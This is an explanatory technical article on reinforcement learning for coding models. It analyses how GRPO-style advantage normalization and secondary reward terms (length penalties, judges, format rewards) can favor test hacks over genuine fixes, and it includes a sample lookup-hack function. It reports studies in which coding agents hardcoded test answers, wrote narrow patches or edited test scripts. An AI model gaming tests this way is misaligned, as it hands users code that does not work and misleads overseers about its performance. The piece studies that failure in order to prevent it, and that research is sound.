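# Secondary reward terms in coding reinforcement learning: do they favor genuine fixes or test hacks?

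## Why passing the tests leaves fixes and hacks tied

Reinforcement learning (RL) for coding trains a language model on programming tasks that a computer can grade. The model writes a program, and the training system runs tests on it and updates the model's weights to make programs like the ones that passed more likely. Because nobody has to read the code, developers can train on many thousands of tasks, but a program that passes the tests without doing the task gets the same reward as a real solution.

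Developers often add smaller terms to the reward, such as penalties for long answers and for drifting from the original model, a bonus for tidy formatting, or a score from another language model that reads the code. When a genuine fix and a hack both pass the tests, only these terms make their rewards differ, and they may favor either one.

### From a task to an update

A task has a problem statement, a place to work and some tests. For competition problems, the tests are lists of inputs with their expected outputs, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes checking code against predefined test cases of this sort. Tasks from real software take more work to build, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline for building them. It starts from a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, that addresses a reported issue. The pipeline separates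 the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests count as valid only if they fail on the broken project and pass once the fix is back in place. This check shows that the tests distinguish the broken project from one particular repair, but it doesn't show how many wrong repairs would also pass. The Qwen Team says the check does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

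The model then makes several attempts at the task. Each sampled attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls and final code, is called a rollout. In the simplest scheme, each rollout receives a pass/fail reward of 1 if its code passes all the training tests and 0 otherwise. *X-Coder* (2026), a project on competitive programming, instead uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the test run with a second model that predicts the 0 or 1.

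To turn rewards into an update, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call a cornerstone for scaling the reasoning of language models. GRPO compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. The comparison yields a group-relative advantage:

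advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within a limit on how far one step may move the model. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question. If 4 of them pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each failing rollout gets an advantage of about −0.58. All four passing rollouts get about +1.73, whatever their code does on inputs outside the tests. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

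### Kinds of test hack

Suppose a task asks for a function that converts a whole number to a Roman numeral, and the tests check only 4, 9, 40 and 1994. The first program below is a genuine fix, meaning a passing solution that does what the task asks, including on inputs the tests omit. The second is a test hack, meaning a passing solution that doesn't do the task.

```python
# Genuine fix
def to_roman(n):
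    pairs = [(1000, "M"), (900, "CM"), (500, "D"), (400, "CD"),
             (100, "C"), (90, "XC"), (50, "L"), (40, "XL"),
             (10, "X"), (9, "IX"), (5, "V"), (4, "IV"), (1, "I")]
    out = ""
    for value, symbol in pairs:
        while n >= value:
            out += symbol
            n -= value
    return out

# Lookup hack
def to_roman(n):
    return {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL", 1994: "MCMXCIV"}[n]
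```

Both programs pass all four tests and earn a reward of 1. Given 2023, the first returns MMXXIII and the second crashes. The second is a lookup hack that returns stored answers for the tested inputs, so it needs another entry for every test added, while the genuine fix needs no changes. A table in the code is not enough to identify a hack, because the genuine fix also has one.

If the entries for 500 and 400 are deleted from the genuine fix, the program still passes all four tests but turns 500 into CCCCC. The patch is now too narrow for the real problem. This could easily be an honest mistake, but it is still a test hack because the label depends on what the program does, not on how the model came to write it.

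An override hack changes or bypasses the tests instead of solving the problem, for instance by altering the expected answers or making the test run ignore failures. Its code stays about the same size no matter how many tests there are.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often coding agents hack the tests when they can easily do so. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of competition problems, and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which the agent could edit. For each problem, they held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten. These held-out tests don't count toward the score the agent is trying to raise, and they help distinguish fixes from hacks.

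Gabor and colleagues use three classes. "Hardcoded test cases" covers lookup hacks and programs that read the answers from the test file while running. The latter do not grow with the number of tests, so they are similar in size to an override hack. "Modified testing procedure" covers changes to the test cases or the script. "Heuristic solutions" are programs with some real structure that work on many of the given cases but fail in general, such as one that solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call the first two classes reward hacking and the third merely misaligned, since a heuristic may be a best effort. Under the pass/fail reward, a heuristic that passes earns 1, the same as any other passing program.

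On the 145 problems with sound tests, hardcoding was rare, appearing in 0.7% of runs by Codex (OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5), 2.1% by Claude Code (Anthropic's, running Claude Sonnet 4) and none by Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code produced heuristics in 20.7%. Hardcoding was more common on the other nine problems, where the tests reject some valid answers. Codex hardcoded on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Only Gemini modified a test script, once, and its program was correct anyway, so none of these runs contains an override hack in the strict sense. All three agents ran 2025 models. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup and found no significant trend over time across developers. Rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so hacking may have moved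 to harder tasks.

Most of Claude Code's heuristic solutions failed even the visible tests, and a hack that fails gets no reward. The relevant figure for training is therefore the hacked share, the fraction of passing rollouts that are test hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, also measures hacking among passing solutions, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to hack. The percentages in *EvilGenie* imply that about 70 of Claude Code's 145 submissions passed the visible tests and that seven of those were hardcoded or heuristic, a hacked share of 10%.

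Held-out tests are an imperfect way to find these cases. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed both the visible and the held-out tests. GPT-5 did better by reading the code. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the whole data set has only 12 confirmed cases.

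A lookup hack also requires the model to know the expected outputs. The *X-Coder* project inspected 700 rollouts from its RL-trained model by hand and found hacking patterns in 60, of which 56 hard-coded memorized sample inputs and outputs. The project graded the rollouts on hidden tests, and 59 of the 60 hacking rollouts failed every one. So a lookup hack earns the same reward as a genuine fix only when the model can see or has memorized the tests that determine the reward.

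Real software offers more room for narrow patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept each training example because the patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, all textually different from the reference fix, and compared their behavior with that of the reference. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% gave a different answer. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different output order, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review included, the rate is 6.4% if both models must judge a fix wrong and 10.5% if only one must. No person labeled any of the patches, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the individual cases are clear enough. One patch special-cases the exact path that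 the test checks. Another is a lookup hack that checks for the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. A third loads 400 of the 589 modules it should load.

Those hacks appeared without anyone asking for them. To measure how many tasks have tests that a hack can pass, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. On eleven tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing the patches, the rate was 57.8%. Those rates count any difference in behavior, and they drop to 8.2% and 21.8% if the difference must show on an input that the issue states. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, similarly reports that every model could saturate the visible tests on every task, while the gap between visible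 and held-out scores widened with longer tasks and smaller models.

Other classifications define reward hacks differently. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds, including flooding the code with comments, which targets style scores more than tests. The Qwen Team counts illegitimate behavior during the attempt. In its data, 4.32% of rollouts retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all rollouts. But a copied upstream fix does work on untested inputs, so by the definitions above it is a genuine fix obtained improperly, and its rates should be reported separately from those of lookup hacks and narrow patches.

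### The reward depends only on the chance of passing

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) formalize the tie in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which includes coding RL. They divide the possible responses to a task into correct responses, hacks (wrong responses that the tests accept) and rejected responses, and they assume that the tests never reject a correct response.

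Write p for the total probability that a response passes, and q for the hacked share. The model then produces a hack with probability pq and a correct response with probability p(1 − q). Correct responses and hacks earn 1 and rejected responses earn 0, so

expected reward = 1 × p(1 − q) + 1 × pq + 0 × (1 − p) = p

and q has dropped out. A model that passes 90% of the time with genuine fixes has the same expected reward as one that passes 90% of the time with hacks. Any mixture between them has that reward too. Dropping the assumption about rejected correct responses does not help, because the expected reward is still the total probability of acceptance. Paying by the fraction of tests passed does not help either, at least among programs that pass them all. Better tests do help, by moving some hacks into the rejected group, but the reward remains indifferent between the genuine fixes and whatever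 hacks are left.

A fix and a hack that both pass the tests get the same reward. The share of hacks can still change during training, because an update that raises the chance of passing may raise the probability of some passing solutions more than others.

### What developers add to the reward

A secondary term is anything a developer adds to the pass/fail reward or to the training objective. There are four main families.

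- Length terms lower the reward for long reasoning, long responses or large code.
- A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from a reference model, a fixed model that is usually the one training started from. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
- Format terms pay for orderly output and tool use, as when *DeepSeek-R1* rewards reasoning inside designated tags, or when *SWE-World* halves the reward of a rollout that does not end by submitting its answer.
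- Judge terms add a score from a language model that reads the code, such as the rubric-based judges that the Qwen Team uses for web pages.

Not every developer uses secondary reward terms. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves out both the KL penalty and the format reward, on the grounds that each can hinder exploration. When a developer does use one, even a small one can matter. Two passing solutions get the same pass/fail reward, so any difference in a secondary term decides which of them scores higher.

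### A running example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one task with 4 training tests, and the probabilities are those of the reference model before any RL.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of passing rollouts | Code length (tokens) | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Genuine fix | 0.20 | 80% | 120 | 1,500 |
| Lookup hack | 0.04 | 16% | 60 (15 per test) | 400 |
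| Override hack | 0.01 | 4% | 25 | 300 |

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. The lookup hack's code grows by 15 tokens with each test, while the other two programs stay the same size. The model writes much less reasoning for either hack than for the fix, because a hack doesn't require it to work out an algorithm.

The reference model passes with probability 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.25, which is also its expected reward. Its hacked share is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If training moved all of the fix's probability onto the lookup hack, the lookup hack would have probability 0.24 and the hacked share would be 100%. If training instead moved the hacks' 0.05 onto the fix, the hacked share would be zero. The expected reward would stay at 0.25 in both cases.

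Such ties would be common. A group of 16 rollouts from this reference model has about a 54% chance of containing at least one genuine fix and at least one hack. A typical group of this kind has 12 wrong answers, 3 genuine fixes and 1 lookup hack. As calculated earlier for 4 passes in 16, the pass/fail reward gives all four passing answers an advantage of +1.73, even though each fix uses 1,620 tokens of reasoning and code and the hack uses 460.

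## How a small added term acts on solutions that all pass

Suppose the model has nearly mastered a task, and all 8 rollouts in a group pass, six with genuine fixes and two with hacks. The pass/fail reward alone provides no learning signal from such a group. Now suppose a secondary term happens to give each hack a small bonus, ε, on top of its reward of 1. A length penalty could do this, because hacks are often shorter, and so could a judge that scores brief code higher.

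The mean reward is now 1 + 0.25ε. Each hack lies 0.75ε above the mean, each fix lies 0.25ε below it, and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is about 0.433ε. GRPO's advantages are therefore

hack: 0.75ε ÷ 0.433ε ≈ +1.73

fix: −0.25ε ÷ 0.433ε ≈ −0.58

and ε has canceled. A bonus of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.001 produce the same update. The hacks get the +1.73 that a passing rollout gets when only 4 of 16 pass, and training pushes down six programs that do the task. If the term favors fixes, the signs flip, and the fixes get +0.58 and the hacks −1.73. The rarer kind always gets the larger number. A single favored hack among eight would get +2.65.

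Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for mathematics problems, where the main reward depends on whether an answer agrees with the majority of the group. Their added term changes a reward by at most 0.05, so it can never lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one. They point out that this bound on the reward does not impose a comparable bound on the advantage. Their training code, like most, adds a tiny constant (here one millionth) to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and the size of ε matters only when ε is about that small.

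Unlike a flat bonus, real terms such as length and judge scores also vary among the fixes, and the division scales up that variation too, whether or not it means anything. Gwak and Ritter tested for this by training a model with random scores as the added term. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without an added term, 26.0% with random scores, and 27.5% and 27.6% with two scores computed from the model's own confidence. The 95% interval for the better score's advantage over random scores includes zero, so part of the gain may come from giving a training signal to groups that would otherwise have had none. They also describe a stricter control, which computes the term as usual and then shuffles its values among the agreeing rollouts in each group. In a coding experiment, comparing the hacked share under the real and shuffled terms would show how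 much of any change came from what the term rewards.

### When some rollouts fail

A small bonus separates hacks from fixes much less when the group includes failures. In a group with 4 failures, 3 fixes and 1 hack, where the hack gets a bonus of 0.05, the mean reward is 0.506 and the standard deviation is also about 0.506, nearly all of it from the difference between passing and failing. Each fix gets an advantage of about +0.97, the hack +1.07 and each failure −1.00. Training therefore reinforces all four passing programs, the hack slightly more than the others. The gap between hack and fix is 0.10, compared with 2.31 in the group where everything passed.

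The effect of a small coefficient depends on the group. In a group of 8 with at least one failure, where the passing rollouts would otherwise tie, a small bonus ε for hacks creates an advantage gap of roughly 2ε to 3ε between hack and fix. The fixes keep a positive advantage as long as ε is less than the number of failures divided by the number of hacks. In a group with no failures, the gap is at least 2 for any ε well above the stabilizing constant.

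Groups with no failures become common as the model improves. The model in the running example passes a quarter of the time, so fewer than one in 60,000 of its groups of 8 would pass entirely. That share rises to 43% at a 90% pass rate and 92% at a 99% pass rate. If a fifth of the passing rollouts are hacks and the bonus is 0.05, then at a 90% pass rate the all-passing groups account for more than nine-tenths of the average gap between hacks and fixes. A term that looked negligible early in training can therefore dominate later, even with the same coefficient.

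Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight solutions were either all correct or all wrong. This figure is a snapshot of one data set and doesn't separate the all-correct groups from the all-wrong ones, but it suggests that all-passing groups are not rare.

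### Changing the division or discarding the group

The "one number" in Bay and Yearick's title is the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, and another variant, DAPO, discards groups where the standard deviation is zero.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which they argued gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. It also removes a division by response length that favors short correct answers. In the all-passing group, Dr. GRPO gives each hack +0.75ε and each fix −0.25ε, so the advantages stay proportional to the coefficient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, gives the same advantages up to a constant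 factor. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) dropped the division by standard deviation in *Learning When to Think* because of a secondary term. Their reward shrinks slightly with each reasoning token in a correct answer, and they wanted those differences to stay small when the whole group is correct.

A third option still divides by the standard deviation but computes it over the whole batch of tasks, as *TRiMS* (2026) does. This works while the batch contains many failures. If nearly every rollout passes, the batch's standard deviation shrinks toward the size of the secondary term, and the cancellation returns.

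DAPO's dynamic sampling draws new groups until it has enough that contain both passing and failing rollouts. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, adopted it because they found that the coefficient of their length penalty canceled in all-correct groups. Their filter counts correct answers, whereas Bay and Yearick describe the filter as removing groups with zero standard deviation. The two rules are equivalent when the reward is pass/fail. Once the reward includes a length or judge term, an all-passing group has a nonzero standard deviation, so a filter that checks the total reward would let it through. The filter must use only the pass/fail results to remove the amplification.

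With ε = 0.05, the advantages are as follows.

| Method | All 8 pass: fix | All 8 pass: hack | 4 fail: fix | 4 fail: hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | +1.73 | +0.97 | +1.07 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.49 | +0.54 |
| GRPO, filtered on passing | discarded | discarded | +0.97 | +1.07 |

Under Dr. GRPO, a small coefficient slows the drift toward hacks but doesn't stop it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each group update is an approximate step toward a target in which a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward divided by a temperature. The temperature is about 1 for Dr. GRPO and equals the group's standard deviation for GRPO. In the all-passing group, GRPO's target therefore gives each hack ten times the weight of each fix for any ε, while Dr. GRPO's target gives it 1.05 times the weight when ε is 0.05.

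That 5% compounds. In the idealized version, where every update reaches its target exactly, 100 updates would multiply the odds of hack against fix by about 148, raising the hacked share in the running example from 20% to 97%. Real updates take much smaller steps, so 100 is not a realistic count, but the pass/fail reward never counteracts the drift. Filtering stops the drift on tasks that the model always passes, but it also removes the effect of any term that was favoring fixes there. A KL penalty can also limit the drift. It usually enters the objective outside the reward, as in Gwak and Ritter's setup, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change its coefficient.

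The effect of removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards depends on the reward. With a plain correctness reward, little changes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% without the division, against 52.6% for a standard run, in a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The difference is about the size of the spread between random seeds. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free, but removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a dense, noisy score. Judge scores on passing code are plausibly dense and noisy too. If noise makes a judge's scores for eight equally good programs differ by a hundredth of a point, the division turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

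The division can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. With larger groups and a bonus for diverse answers, the division moved the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds in real training, although the bonus was for diversity and the answers were not programs.

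The size of the length penalty still mattered when Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The weaker of their two penalties gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, presumably because the coefficient doesn't cancel in mixed groups. Neither penalty was small. At the average redundant length they measured, 1,400 tokens, the weaker one subtracted 0.28 from a correct answer's reward and the stronger one subtracted 0.70. They also found that DAPO matched GRPO's 250-step accuracy in 50 steps, but they credit a separate DAPO penalty on overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

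### Gating the term on passing

A gated term counts only for rollouts that pass the tests. Without a gate, the term also applies to failures, so a failing rollout can earn more total reward than a passing one.

Suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.0001. In the running example, a genuine fix uses 1,620 tokens and ends with a reward of 0.838. But the model chooses an approach before the attempt passes or fails, so the choice depends on expected reward. On a harder task, where a full attempt of the same length passes 10% of the time, the expected reward for trying is 0.10 − 0.162 = −0.062, while giving up after 50 tokens yields −0.005. Below a pass rate of about 16%, giving up has the higher expected reward, even though every passing rollout scores higher than every failing one. An ungated term does more than break ties when a change of approach gains more reward from the term than it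 loses through a lower chance of passing.

With a gate, trying earns 0.10 × 0.838 = 0.084 and giving up earns nothing. A gated bonus can still favor an approach that is less likely to pass. With a bonus of 0.05, an approach that passes 49% of the time and gets the bonus is worth more than one that passes 50% of the time without it (0.5145 against 0.50). But a bonus of this size can never make up for losing more than about 5% of the existing chance of passing.

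Gating also keeps the advantages at zero in groups where every solution fails. Without it, dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the term there too, and training reinforces the shortest or tidiest failure. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) warns about this for length penalties and argues that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths in the group converge. They can't under the standard formula, since two unequal rewards in a group of two always give advantages of +1 and −1. But the advantages do stay at full size however small the length differences are, and the paper's remedy of penalizing only correct answers fixes this by setting them to zero.

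The best evidence on gating comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained reasoning models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME, a set of competition problems, before this training. GRPO lowered the score to 50.2% with the ungated length reward and to 53.3% with a gated one. But gating raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight of the ungated reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, so a smaller coefficient was a poor substitute for a gate.

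For a tie between a fix and a hack, though, the gate does nothing. Both pass, so both collect the term.

### Shaping that cannot break ties

There is a well-known way to add rewards without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential-based shaping, which assigns a number called a potential to every state and pays the model for the change in potential at each step:

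added reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Here γ is the discount applied to future rewards. If γ = 1 and the potential is the number of tests that currently pass, a coding agent that goes from 0 passing tests to 2 and then to 4 receives +2 and +2. By convention the potential is zero once the episode has ended, so the last step gives −4 and the total is zero.

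Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to a fix and a hack. Along every route, the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only minus the potential of the starting state, which all rollouts on a task share. Subtracting the group mean removes this total. Optimal policies that were tied therefore remain tied, though the shaping can still speed up learning in methods that assign credit to individual steps.

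Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any added reward not of this form changes the optimal policy in some task. A developer who wants a term to favor fixes over hacks therefore has to give up the guarantee. If the potential kept its value at the end, for instance by reflecting the length of the final program, different totals would break the tie, but the term would then be an ordinary length bonus with the usual risks.

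### Combining several rewards

Developers who use more than one secondary term usually normalize a weighted sum of all the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the resulting advantages depend most on whichever reward varies most within the group. When every solution in the group passes, the pass/fail reward doesn't vary, so the secondary terms alone determine the advantages. The proposed correction rescales each reward by its variance. It prevented the model from exploiting one reward at the expense of the others in tests on simple choice problems, translation and instruction following, none of which involved coding.

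Liu and colleagues describe a related problem with summing rewards. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second gap is twice as large. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by its weight, adds them, and then normalizes across the batch. Before that last step, a hack bonus with a weight of 0.05 gives the hacks +0.09 and the fixes −0.03 in the all-passing group, so the weight no longer cancels. But the size of the differences within the term still cancels, so a judge that scores hacks 0.80 and fixes 0.79 has the same effect as one that scores them 1 and 0. If almost every group in the batch passes entirely, the final normalization also scales the secondary term up again.

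Separate normalization did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. Plain GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format, scoring 0%. This is a drawback of the Dr. GRPO remedy, because a term too weak to favor hacks may also be too weak to teach what the developer added it for.

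They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems, with rewards for the fraction of tests passed, for short responses (gated on passing every test) and for code that runs without errors. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, adding the error reward cut the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile from 14.1% to 3.9% when the rewards were combined in a weighted sum, and from 13.2% to 2.5% when each reward was normalized separately. Average test pass rates stayed between 63% and 66%. These results are little help in comparing fixes with hacks, because both usually earn the same rewards. A program that passes every test has normally run without errors, and in the running example both the fix and the lookup hack are far below a 4,000-token limit. The researchers measured only test results, length and errors, so the share of hacked solutions is unknown.

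Another option is strict priority, in which the developer ranks rollouts first by whether they pass and uses the secondary term only to break ties. Gwak and Ritter's bounded bonus produces this ordering within a group. Strict priority protects the pass rate well, but when a fix and a hack both pass, the secondary term alone determines which ranks higher, so the method favors fixes only to the extent that the term does.

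Pareto ranking places one program above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, so the checks don't have to be combined into a single score. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains on these comparisons, treating each test as a separate check and leaving programs with identical results unordered. Comparing a fix and a hack that both pass all the tests therefore favors neither. If a developer added brevity as another check, a short hack that passes all the tests would rank above a long fix that does the same. A short program that fails a test would also no longer rank below a long one that passes them all, so passing the tests would no longer take priority.

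Pareto ranking helps earlier, among programs that don't yet pass everything. Yamashita and colleagues tested it on a small program-writing task in which the output depends on whether a number is divisible by 3, by 11 or by both, with 60 inputs as checks. Pareto ranking reached a 90% chance of passing all the checks in all five runs, while GRPO with the fraction of checks passed as its reward did so in one. After about 150,000 sampled programs, GRPO's programs passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, the one input divisible by both numbers. With Pareto ranking, the chance was 99.3%. Without 33 among the checks, the ranking could not have distinguished programs that handled it correctly from those that didn't.

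## Penalties on the length of reasoning and responses

Long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting, so developers often penalize it during training. The penalty usually covers the whole rollout, including reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. The program is a small part of that total, and penalties on code size alone raise different issues. In the running example, a genuine fix takes 1,620 tokens, of which 120 are code, and a lookup hack takes 460. Most length penalties therefore favor the hack, although some forms leave the two tied.

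### A price per token

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

reward = pass/fail reward − λ × length

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) expresses the same penalty as α × length ÷ maximum length. With α = 0.4 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, so the fix earns 0.838, as calculated earlier, and the hack earns 0.954.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues against any fixed λ. Suppose accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then levels off. Under the penalty, reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Once accuracy levels off, another token adds nothing, so that length always comes earlier, and the model stops reasoning before its accuracy peaks.

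That argument assumes a single curve relating length to accuracy. When the tests can be hacked, there are at least two, because the hack reaches its full pass rate after 460 tokens and the fix after 1,620. Even a λ too small to shorten either solution noticeably gives the hack a higher reward than the fix.

The paper's remedy is to start λ below zero, so that longer answers earn a bonus, and later raise it steadily from zero. This favors genuine fixes early in training. But the penalty applies late in training, when all-passing groups are most common, and under plain GRPO the size of λ cancels out in those groups.

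Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a curved cost for its coding model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it as

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the curvature and x measures effort. Cursor computes x as a weighted combination of thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool output, final message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The cost rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the model should be quick on easy requests and still free to think about hard ones.

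To see how the curve treats ties, take the invented values k = 1 and q = 2, and let x be thousands of tokens. The penalty simplifies to x ÷ (1 + x), which is 0.62 for the fix and 0.32 for the hack before any weighting. On a harder task where the fix takes 16,200 tokens and the hack still takes 460, the gap in tokens is nearly fourteen times as large, but the gap in penalty only doubles. The penalties for two long rollouts of 16,200 and 15,040 tokens would differ by 0.004. A curved penalty therefore differs little between long fixes, but it still gives a large advantage to a hack that skips the work.

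Cursor found that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Cursor also saw the model begin to leave long chains of thought in code comments during training. It doesn't name a cause, but a penalty that weighs thinking tokens more heavily than edit tokens would encourage this.

### Limits and budgets

The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that transcribes documents, describes a typical soft limit, in which the penalty is zero while a rollout stays within the allowed length and then rises linearly to one. If the penalty starts at 3,000 tokens and reaches its maximum at 4,000, both programs in the running example avoid it and stay tied. It affects only tasks whose fixes run past 3,000 tokens.

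*FrogNano* (2026), a project that trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, turned off the usual linear penalty on overlong answers and gave each successful run a free allowance of N tokens instead:

reward = 1 if length ≤ N, and 1 − α × ln(length ÷ N) above that

With N = 2,000, the fix and the hack still earn the same reward. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the fix's reward drops to 0.95. The project also filters groups on the task reward before applying the penalty, so the penalty acts only in groups with mixed task rewards. Another rule penalizes long fixes more heavily by giving 0.5 to a run that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns or time.

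A hard cap goes further. *SIRI* (2025) uses one from an earlier project, DeepScaleR, which pays 1 only if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens. With a cap of 1,000, the fixes in the running example count as failures and the lookup hack is the only success. Gating the penalty on passing can't help, because the cap has changed what counts as passing. *HMPO* (2026) has a smoother version in which a correct answer's reward falls along a cosine curve as its length approaches a budget b, and is zero from b onward:

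reward = min(1, cos(π × length ÷ 2b) + λ)

Here λ is a small bonus rather than a penalty. With b = 2,000 and λ = 0.2, the fix earns a reward of 0.49 and the hack earns 1.

Some length budgets apply to the average across rollouts instead of to each rollout. *LACONIC* (2026) trains with a target for average length and adjusts the weight on length during training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with targets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the average quickly fell below the target and then stayed near it. In coding, a model can also reach a target by changing its mix of fixes and hacks. If the model in the running example always passed and 20% of its solutions were still hacks, its average length would be about 1,380 tokens. It could meet a target of 1,000 tokens by shortening its fixes, or by increasing the share of hacks to about 52% without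 shortening any solutions.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) uses no per-token penalty. The model answers several problems in one response with a shared token budget, and unfinished problems earn nothing. Extra reasoning lowers the reward only if it leaves too few tokens to finish another problem. In the running example, four fixes take 6,480 tokens, so under a budget of 7,000 they earn the same reward as four hacks. Under a budget of 5,000, only three fixes fit, so a response that attempts four scores lower than one with two fixes and two hacks (4,160 tokens).

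The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other designs, including penalties that adjust to the model's current accuracy and prompts that state a target length. A reward for closeness to a target does not necessarily favor the shorter program. If the target is 1,600 tokens, the fix is off by 20 tokens and the hack by 1,140, so the reward favors the fix.

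### Length compared with other correct answers

Another form compares each rollout with the other correct ones in its group:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), with z = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts. Accuracy is 1 or 0, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, every correct rollout scores between 0.6 and 1 and every incorrect one scores 0, so an incorrect rollout can never outscore a correct one by being shorter.

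In the running example, a typical group of 16 rollouts has four that pass: three fixes and one lookup hack. The mean length of these four is 1,330, with a standard deviation of about 502.

fix: z = 290 ÷ 502 ≈ 0.58, σ(z) ≈ 0.64, R ≈ 1 − 0.4 × 0.64 ≈ 0.74

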